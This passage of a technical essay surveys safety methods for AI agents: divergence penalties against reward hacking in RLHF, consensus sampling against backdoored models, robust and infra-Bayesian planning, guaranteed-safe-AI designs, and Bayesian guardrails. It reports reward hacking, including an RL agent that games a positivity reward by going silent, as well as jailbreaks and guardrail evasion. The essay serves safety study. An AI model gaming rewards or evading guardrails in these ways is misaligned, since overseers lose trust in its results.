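Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a stronger one, not used in training, scored the results. Since ordinary reward scores seem to be light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses.

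With a KL penalty and heavy tails, the training reward kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, that score rose and levelled off. A second test used an attack that searches for meaningless token sequences with high rewards, so nobody had to alter the scores. The score again rose and then fell with the KL penalty, but levelled off with penalties of order 2 and 4.

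These results agree with the theory, but some of the added stability at higher orders may come from a stricter penalty. The first test used a coefficient of 1 for every order, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a higher-order penalty with the same coefficient is at least as strict.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients during training, which doesn't measure divergence from a base model. In its RLHF tests, the gradient penalty consistently did better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference model did slightly better than the gradient penalty. A gradient penalty doesn't cap the probability ratio, so Taylor's theorem gives no bound for the resulting model, however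 well the penalty works.

As of 2026, KL is still the familiar penalty, but theory and small experiments both support stricter ones when errors have heavy tails. None of the experiments covers the case where a ratio cap is really needed, which is a harm so rare that it probably wouldn't appear in any evaluation.

### When the base distribution is itself a guess

All these limits measure distance from γ, and so far we have assumed that γ is the distribution people trust. For a language model, γ is usually a learned prediction of what people would write, so the problem in the example of the driver and the ford applies here too. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the imitator and the agent both take some action with probability 0.005 and people never take it. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

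Imitation learning makes this kind of error likely, because it penalises a model heavily for ruling out things people do and only lightly for allowing things they don't. Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise does something no person would do. Its predictions of human behaviour are only about 0.01 nats worse than a perfect imitator's. But if those inhuman actions have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer will always choose one of them.

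An ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people and favours simple ones has this problem too. The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, and then predicts that the people will pursue the stated reward almost perfectly. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if the twin takes Δ more bits to describe, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. An agent that switches to pursuing the reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and that effect grows extremely slowly.

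The same argument applies to a ratio cap. The imitator assigns the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), so the policy's ratio is at most 2^Δ. If Δ is 20, a quantilizer with q of about one in a million could follow that policy every time. A larger q offers more protection, but how much depends on how simple the unwanted behaviour is.

Cohen and his co-authors tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent playing the teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a fixed budget for its KL divergence from Mixtral over each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted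 further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. A policy that always behaved in a way the base model does once in 22,000 conversations would diverge from it by 10 nats. The experimenters doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. The agent was at least as silent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so the experimenters recommend limiting the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

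### A third kind of uncertainty

An error in γ is separate from an error about what is harmful or what an action leads to. Suppose a firm knows exactly how much harm every trade does and how likely each outcome is, but has misjudged how often its traders make each trade. Taylor's theorem still holds for a quantilizer built on the firm's estimate, provided k is the expected cost of actions drawn from that estimate. But the traders' record is then no longer direct evidence for k. The firm could sample trades from the estimate and inspect them, though a sample with no disasters would be weak evidence about rare ones, as it was for the traders.

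To bound the quantilizer's expected cost relative to the traders', the firm needs a limit on how much the estimate overstates any action's probability. If the estimate never gives an action more than M times the traders' probability, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most M/q times theirs. A good average fit doesn't guarantee a finite M, since M is infinite in the example of the 99% accurate imitator.

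Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator for which M is 1 with high probability. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is among them, no action gets more than its true probability. They prove that a KL limit relative to this imitator also holds relative to the people it imitates. A ratio cap also holds, for the same reason. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are wary of using an ensemble of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

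Developers may also have several candidates for γ and not know which to trust. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe, where k is the number of models, not a base cost. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that response, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer.

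Suppose two of three models give a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and the third gives it one half. Picking a model at random would produce the response about one time in six. With s = 2, consensus sampling produces and accepts it with a probability of one in a million per attempt, so at most one in 100,000 over R = 10 attempts. In general, the probability of harm is at most R times the average for the safest s models, whatever set of responses counts as harmful. R takes the place of 1/q in the quantilizer bound, but the comparison is with the safest models, which nobody has to identify.

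The drawback is that the algorithm often returns nothing, since even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long response. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and gives less weight to models that seem unsafe for the task. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

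## Robust and infra-Bayesian agents: the worst case over a set of world dynamics

Quantilizers and their relatives need a trusted source of actions, such as a group of traders, a human driver or the safest few of several models. An agent can do without one if its designers trust the utility function instead. It then treats the world dynamics as unknown and applies maximin over a set of possible dynamics.

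### Preferences that imply a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989) derives this rule from axioms about preferences. It starts with a second example from Ellsberg, in which two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, while the mix in urn B is unknown. Correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. As with the marbles, no single probability distribution fits these preferences.

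Suppose a person thinks the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and she values money in proportion to its amount. A bet on either colour from urn B has a worst-case expected value of $40, compared with $50 for a bet on urn A. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose her colour, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever urn B contains, so her worst-case expected value rises to $50.

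Ordinary expected utility theory forbids this pattern. Its independence axiom requires that if two bets are equally good, mixing each of them with the same third bet leaves them equally good. Here red and black are equally good, but mixing red with red gives a bet worth $40, while mixing black with red gives the coin toss, worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only when the third option is a sure thing, which can't offset the risk in either bet. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. They prove that a person satisfies these two axioms and some standard ones exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

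The set in this theorem describes how the person chooses, and it may not contain the urn's true probabilities. If urn B has only ten black balls, her bet on black has an expected value of $10, not the $40 she counted on. So the axioms are a reason to use maximin with some set, but a guarantee also requires evidence that the set contains the true probabilities.

### The robust Bellman equation

Maximin is harder to apply when an agent makes many moves, because the worst case must then cover the entire future. In a Markov decision process with known transitions, planners avoid looking at whole futures by giving each state a value. The value is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with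 Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended it to unknown transitions. If P(s, m) is the set of possible next-state distributions after move m in state s, the robust equation is

v(s) = max over m of { R(s, m) + λ × min over p in P(s, m) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) },

where R(s, m) is the immediate reward and λ the discount factor.

For example, suppose a delivery van at the depot can try to reach the forest by a bridge or by a ford. The planner's current values are 20 for the forest, 10 for the depot and 0 for the river, and λ is 0.9. The bridge toll is 2.

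| Route | Immediate reward | Chance of reaching the forest | Otherwise | Value at the middle of the range | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −2 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Back at the depot | 14.65 | 14.2 |
| Ford | 0 | 0.7 to 0.95 | In the river | 14.85 | 12.6 |

The worst case for the bridge is −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) = 14.2, and for the ford it is 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 = 12.6. The robust planner therefore chooses the bridge, although a planner who used the middle of each range would choose the ford. The depot's value then becomes 14.2 instead of 10, and the planner repeats the calculation for every state until the values settle.

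The extra computation is small if the sets have a convenient shape. Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend sets of distributions within some KL divergence of the observed frequencies, because finding the worst member then takes only a search over one variable. KL divergence limits the opponent here, whereas in language model training it limits the agent. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals for each transition probability, as in the van example, can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

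They also distinguish between an opponent who chooses the transitions once and one who may change them at every step. The first usually matches what people believe about the world, but the resulting problem seems hard to solve. The robust equation assumes the second. Its guarantee still holds in a world that never changes, because the opponent may choose the same transitions at every step.

### A separate opponent for every move

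The robust equation takes the minimum separately for each state and move, so it assumes that the opponent's choice for one doesn't restrict its choice for another. Iyengar calls this assumption rectangularity. It is reasonable if the bridge and the ford fail for unrelated reasons, but not if a single unknown fact affects both.

An example in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how much this can matter. One of two moves leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other to a bad state with reward 0. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. It doesn't know which move is the good one, but only two worlds are possible, and the true one never changes. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, an agent that knew the good move would get a total discounted reward of 4.74.

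| What the opponent may choose | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two worlds, permanently | Toss a coin once, then keep the move if it worked and switch if it didn't | 4.29 |
| A new world at each visit, before the agent's coin lands | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| A separate result for each move | Any | 0 |

In the last row, the opponent makes both moves lead to the bad state, which happens in neither possible world. This is the rectangular case for states and moves. The guarantee of 0 is correct, since the larger set includes both possible worlds, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. The middle row uses a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose separately for each state but not for each move. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops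 fast methods for many sets of this kind.

Dropping rectangularity altogether makes planning much harder. As in the first row, the best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier. For some convex sets, even computing a given policy's worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large problem.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Robust planning usually starts from a fixed model with uncertain numbers in it. Infra-Bayesianism applies worst-case reasoning to an agent's beliefs about entire histories. Alexander Appel (under the name Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to address a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees that its predictions become accurate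 assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly true.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the problem with a sequence of coin flips. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at first. After n flips with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). In fact, the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the first seven flips, the agent gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. At the end of every later run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up in the next run. It favours the wrong side for about the first third of each run, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

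Adding this pattern to the hypotheses would fix the example, but Gelb argues that no agent can do this for the real world. A world that contains the agent is more complex than the agent, so the agent can't contain an exact model of it. The same problem arises when two agents try to predict each other.

The infra-Bayesian solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that agree with the part it describes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but has only a set of possibilities for what the people around it will do. The people may choose among these possibilities in any way, including in response to the robot's earlier actions, and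 the hypothesis is true as long as they choose one of them. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is its lower expectation, which is the policy's smallest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

Gelb compares the two kinds of belief with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega picks which one to ask. The other player can either refuse to bet or answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Under any such distribution, either yes or no is at least 50% likely for the question asked, so Bob expects to gain at least $0.05 and bets. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses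 $0.475 per round on average.

Ingrid's belief is the set of all distributions Bob could have chosen. For any pair of answers she might give, the set contains a distribution in which Omega asks the question she gets wrong, so she refuses. Her refusal depends on Omega being able to predict everything she does. If Ingrid could toss a coin after hearing the question, and Omega couldn't foresee the result, she would be right half the time and gain an expected $0.05 per round.

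### Updating without losing the other branches

An agent with a set of distributions also needs a way to learn. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution, the obvious method, can make the agent abandon a good plan. For example, someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the marble is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow and bets on red or blue, winning 1 if the bet is right.

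Before the draw, planning to bet on blue is better, because the agent then wins if the marble is blue or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3. If it plans to bet on red, its probability of winning could be as low as 1/3. Now suppose the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. If the urn has n blue marbles, the probability of blue is now n/(30 + n), which could be 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to red. An agent that always switches is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance of winning, when keeping its bet on blue would have guaranteed 2/3.

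The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the branches that the observation ruled out. Each member of the set has a probability distribution, a scale and an offset, and it gives a policy the value

scale × (expected utility) + offset.

At first, the scale is 1 and the offset is 0. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the distribution, multiplies the scale by the probability of the observation, and increases the offset by the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. For the member with n blue marbles, the new scale is (30 + n)/90 and the new offset is (60 − n)/90. Betting on blue is then worth n/90 + (60 − n)/90 = 2/3 for every n, while betting on red is still worth only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

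A final step rescales the set so that a constant utility of 0 has value 0 and a constant utility of 1 has value 1. This step changes nothing in this example. If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every remaining choice, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would.

### Worlds that react to the policy

In some situations, the outcome depends on what others expect the agent to do as well as what it does. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. In Aryal and colleagues' version, a transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. An agent that treats the contents as already fixed takes both boxes, because taking the transparent box always adds $1.

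The infra-Bayesian agent instead evaluates whole policies, including how each one affects the prediction. If the predictor is 90% accurate, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average, and taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better when the accuracy is above 55%. In simulations, the agent found the best policy at every accuracy tested.

This result doesn't depend on maximin. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was no set of dynamics to take the worst case over. Any agent that ranked policies by expected reward, taking the predictor's reaction into account, would have made the same choice.

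### The experiments of May 2026

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It stores only the corner points of each set, which is enough because the update never creates new corners. When the set had a single member, the agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent on four test problems.

Their first test of worst-case behaviour was the two-lever problem described earlier, where the chance of reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees it at least a 0.4 chance of reward. Each classical agent in the comparison started out certain that each lever's chance was at a particular end of its range. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, an agent certain that the first lever is better loses an expected 0.5 per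 round compared with pulling the second. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest possible expected loss is 0.3 per round, which occurs when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

The comparison measures regret, which maximin doesn't minimise. An agent that pulled the second lever with probability 0.625 and the first otherwise would have a worst-case regret of only 0.19 per round, but its guaranteed reward would fall to about 0.36. Gilboa and Schmeidler also distinguish Abraham Wald's minimax loss rule, which their theorem supports, from the rule of minimising worst-case regret, which Leonard Savage suggested.

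In the second test, the trap bandit, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Some worlds are also risky, meaning that the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign prior probabilities to both. A greedy agent always takes the arm that looks best, while a Thompson-sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

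| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

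The regrets fit runs of 100 pulls and a trap that goes off on 1% of pulls. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6 to the expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once before avoiding it. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling it until the trap went off, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 pulls.

In mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. It gave up more than half of the reward it could have earned to avoid a trap that was almost never present.

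The Bayesian agent also failed only because its prior was very poor. If it gives a risky world the probability x, it values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10x and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the better-paying arm whenever x is above 0.04. A prior of 5% or 50% would have made it cautious from the start, though both are far below the actual 99% share of risky worlds. The experiment shows that a set can replace a prior when nobody can choose one sensibly, but a wide range of priors would have worked as well.

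Both bandit tests have two arms and no states, so no action affects what the agent can do later. The researchers chose the sets by hand. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large collections of hypotheses and multi-step decisions as future work.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics are in the set, or are no worse than some member of it for the policy the agent follows. In the two-lever problem, the agent still gets at least 0.4 per round if the second lever's chance of reward is 0.9, which is outside the set. The guarantee also holds if the first lever never gives a reward, because the agent never pulls it.

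The utility function must also include the harm, which it didn't in the earlier example of the lever that hurt somebody in the next room. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because the reward included the −1,000. If the trap injured a bystander instead and the reward didn't include the injury, the agent would pull the arm with the higher reward in nearly every round. Adding more dynamics to the set wouldn't help, because the agent would still compare the arms by the same reward.

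### Is maximin too cautious?

The standard complaint about maximin is that the worst member of the set determines the decision, however far-fetched it is, as in the trap bandit. A far-fetched member can also make the agent indifferent between its options. Suppose the two-lever problem also includes the possibility that the machine is broken and neither lever ever pays. Both levers then have a worst case of 0, so maximin no longer gives a reason to prefer the second one.

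One reply is that infra-Bayesianism lets an agent combine sets with ordinary probabilities, one inside the other. If the agent gives the broken machine a probability of 1% and keeps the original set for the other 99%, the lower expectation is 0.396 for the second lever and 0.297 for the first, so it pulls the second lever again. If the designers of the trap bandit were confident that at most 3% of worlds were risky, they could use a set containing every probability of a risky world from 0 to 0.03. The better-paying arm would then be worth at least 0.4, and the agent would choose it over the other arm's 0.3. This makes the agent less cautious, but it requires the kind of judgement about probabilities that the set was supposed to avoid. If the designers are wrong about the 3%, the agent is exposed to the trap.

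Appel and Kosoy reply that a learning agent can do better than its initial worst case when the world isn't hostile. Their agent has a collection of set-valued hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best worst-case value under a true hypothesis. Suppose the two-lever agent also considers a narrower hypothesis, in which the first lever's chance of reward is never below 0.6. If that hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret will eventually average about 0.6 or more per round. Otherwise, it falls back on the wider hypothesis and still averages close to 0.4. Aryal's agent couldn't benefit from a more rewarding first lever because it had only the wider hypothesis.

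Learning of this kind requires the agent to take some risks. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome of each arm. Its simplest algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case within that region. When an arm's results fall outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region. The agent is pessimistic about the outcomes it considers possible, but at first it considers too few, and it learns about the bad ones by experiencing them. This is acceptable when the losses in each round are limited and the same arms remain available afterwards, but not when a single pull could cause permanent damage.

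A refined version of the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. Appel and Kosoy have a similar regret bound for robust reinforcement learning with states, for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one exists.

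## Harm bounds from learned world models: guaranteed safe AI, Bayesian oracles and pessimistic agents

Worst-case planning requires a set of possible world dynamics, and in most of the examples so far someone chose it by hand. Nilim and El Ghaoui build it around observed frequencies. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that an agent can only build the set this way if it has already explored widely enough to see the failures it is supposed to avoid. For example, a van that has never entered a ford has no record of how often vans get stuck there.

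Engineers could instead write a model and mark where they are unsure, or a learning system could keep every hypothesis that is plausible given its evidence.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what each action could lead to. The safety specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding an accident. The verifier calculates that number or proves a bound on it, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is acceptable.

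Suppose a firm wants to run a driverless delivery van. The world model covers the brakes, the roads and the pedestrians. The specification requires the chance of hitting anyone on a trip to be below one in a million, and the verifier has to prove that the steering software meets this requirement. It doesn't matter how the engineers produced the software, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

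The formal definition lets the world model return a set of distributions, such as a credal set, for each state and action. Dalrymple and colleagues mainly want such sets for modelling people, since a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable seems out of reach. The firm could allow pedestrians to do anything physically possible, but the proof would then have to cover every such behaviour. If that includes people throwing themselves in front of the van, the firm could perhaps prove safety only for a parked van. It would have to narrow the set, and the guarantee would then depend on its judgement about which behaviours to exclude.

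The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 for a hundred steps but 0.37 for a thousand, so long tasks need a very accurate model or frequent new checks.

Some critics argue that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. I find this only partly convincing, because a plan's success and its side effects can depend on different facts. For example, a trader can make money reliably without being able to predict whose pension will lose value. Dalrymple and colleagues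 also point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so outsiders can challenge them.

### Satisfying a specification without maximising

Unlike most utility functions, a specification can be completely satisfied. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to "relieve optimisation pressure". Once the van's accident risk is below one in a million, the specification gives the system no reason to reduce it further, for instance by seizing control of the traffic lights.

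This resembles satisficing, but the specification doesn't determine which acceptable policy the software follows, so it may still maximise profit among them. The formal definition also lets a policy return a distribution over actions, but doesn't compare that distribution with a trusted one. The ratio between the probabilities they assign to an action can therefore be arbitrarily large, so Taylor's bound doesn't apply.

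A harm that nobody specified is therefore unlimited unless it happens to accompany a specified one. The van will leak oil into a stream if the most profitable policy that passes does so. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss broader specifications that would be sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring the system to have no incentive to influence the outside world. That requirement would rule out many unlisted harms, but it would also rule out delivering parcels. They suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them, when the right one is uncertain. This helps with harms that at least one of them covers.

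### The open agency architecture and the ARIA programme

Dalrymple (davidad) had earlier sketched a more ambitious version called the open agency architecture. A summary quoted in *Gaia Network* describes using systems close to human-level AI to build a detailed simulation of the world, training an AI inside it, and formally verifying that the AI respects "coarse preferences" and avoids catastrophe. Coarse preferences fit the idea of a specification that a system can satisfy without pushing any quantity to an extreme. In a note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in March 2024, Dalrymple called the draft largely outdated and referred readers to his new research programme, Safeguarded AI, which he still regarded as an open agency architecture.

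The funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. In a 2025 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs.

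The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help. ARIA later handed the programme from davidad to Nora Ammann. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. By August 2026, ARIA was reviewing further applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund only a few.

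Credal sets remain part of the research agenda. Ammann wants a mathematical framework for both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and lists imprecise probabilities among the kinds of model the programme aims to support. But the first applications are proofs about software, which mostly require a model of the computer and of what an attacker can do, so they won't provide much evidence about whether anyone can build a trustworthy set of dynamics for a market or a city.

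### Asking the most worrying plausible theory

A system could learn its set of dynamics from evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm looks too high. The guardrail uses many theories of the world, each of which predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior as data arrive.

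Suppose a van is about to cross a ford, and the guardrail has four theories of the riverbed.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm gravel | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Loose stones | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Soft patches | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Deep channel | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate of the chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 3%. If the firm accepts risks of up to 5%, the van may cross. But this estimate would be far too low if the riverbed had soft patches.

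For independent data from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues propose choosing the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and using that theory's prediction. Here that is the theory of soft patches, so the estimate is 30% and the guardrail blocks the crossing. They prove that after enough observations, an estimate chosen this way is never below the true theory's. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any theory with a larger product must predict more harm.

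We can't tell from the proposition how many observations are enough. If the river has a deep channel, the true chance of harm is 60%, so the estimate of 30% is still too low. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its choices affect what it sees next.

### A bound for data that the agent influences

For dependent data, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. This holds because the posterior's reciprocal doesn't rise on average. They compare the reciprocal to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell when it got there and make money on average.

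This limits the chance of harm to at most the largest product in the table divided by δ and by the true theory's prior. The limit is simple but weak. With equal priors of 0.25 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.012/0.0125 = 0.96, which would block almost anything.

In a stronger result, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in this set, so the estimate is never below the true chance of harm.

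In the example, the theorem requires α to be below 0.0125. With α = 0.012, the guardrail drops the deep channel and keeps the other three theories, so its estimate is 30%. With α = 0.005, it would keep all four and estimate 60%. With α = 0.1, it would keep only gravel and stones and estimate 2%, but the theorem would not apply.

The remaining theories form a set of possible dynamics determined by the evidence and a prior. A mixture of these theories can't predict a higher chance of harm than the worst of them does, so the guardrail's estimate is also the worst case over the credal set they generate. The prior determines how much evidence against a theory is required before the guardrail may ignore it, and if the true theory has a prior of zero, no value of α is small enough to keep it in the set.

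### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten visible features, each present or absent, and an unknown list determined which features earned a point. The reward for pulling an arm was its number of points plus random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were therefore the most dangerous, as they might be for a firm whose profits conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

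They compared four guardrails, each of which blocked an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion was above some limit.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 10% per pull |
| Averages over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit; frequent explosions and generally less reward than the guardrail with the true theory when the limit was looser |
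| Largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious |
| Worst theory in the α set | Few explosions and little reward with α near 0; frequent explosions with α near 1 |

Even with perfect knowledge, a 10% limit on the chance of an explosion per pull isn't safe, because 25 pulls at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail did about as well as the averaging one, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but the theorem gives no guarantee at these values. With 1,024 possible lists and a uniform prior, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test with larger values of α, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, so the good overall record came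 from the less dangerous arms. The experiment supports the theory, but it also shows that the settings with a guarantee may let the agent do very little.

The simulation was small enough to calculate the posterior over every theory. For a realistic world model, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior and search for the worrying theories. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of such a network as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

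### What counts as harm

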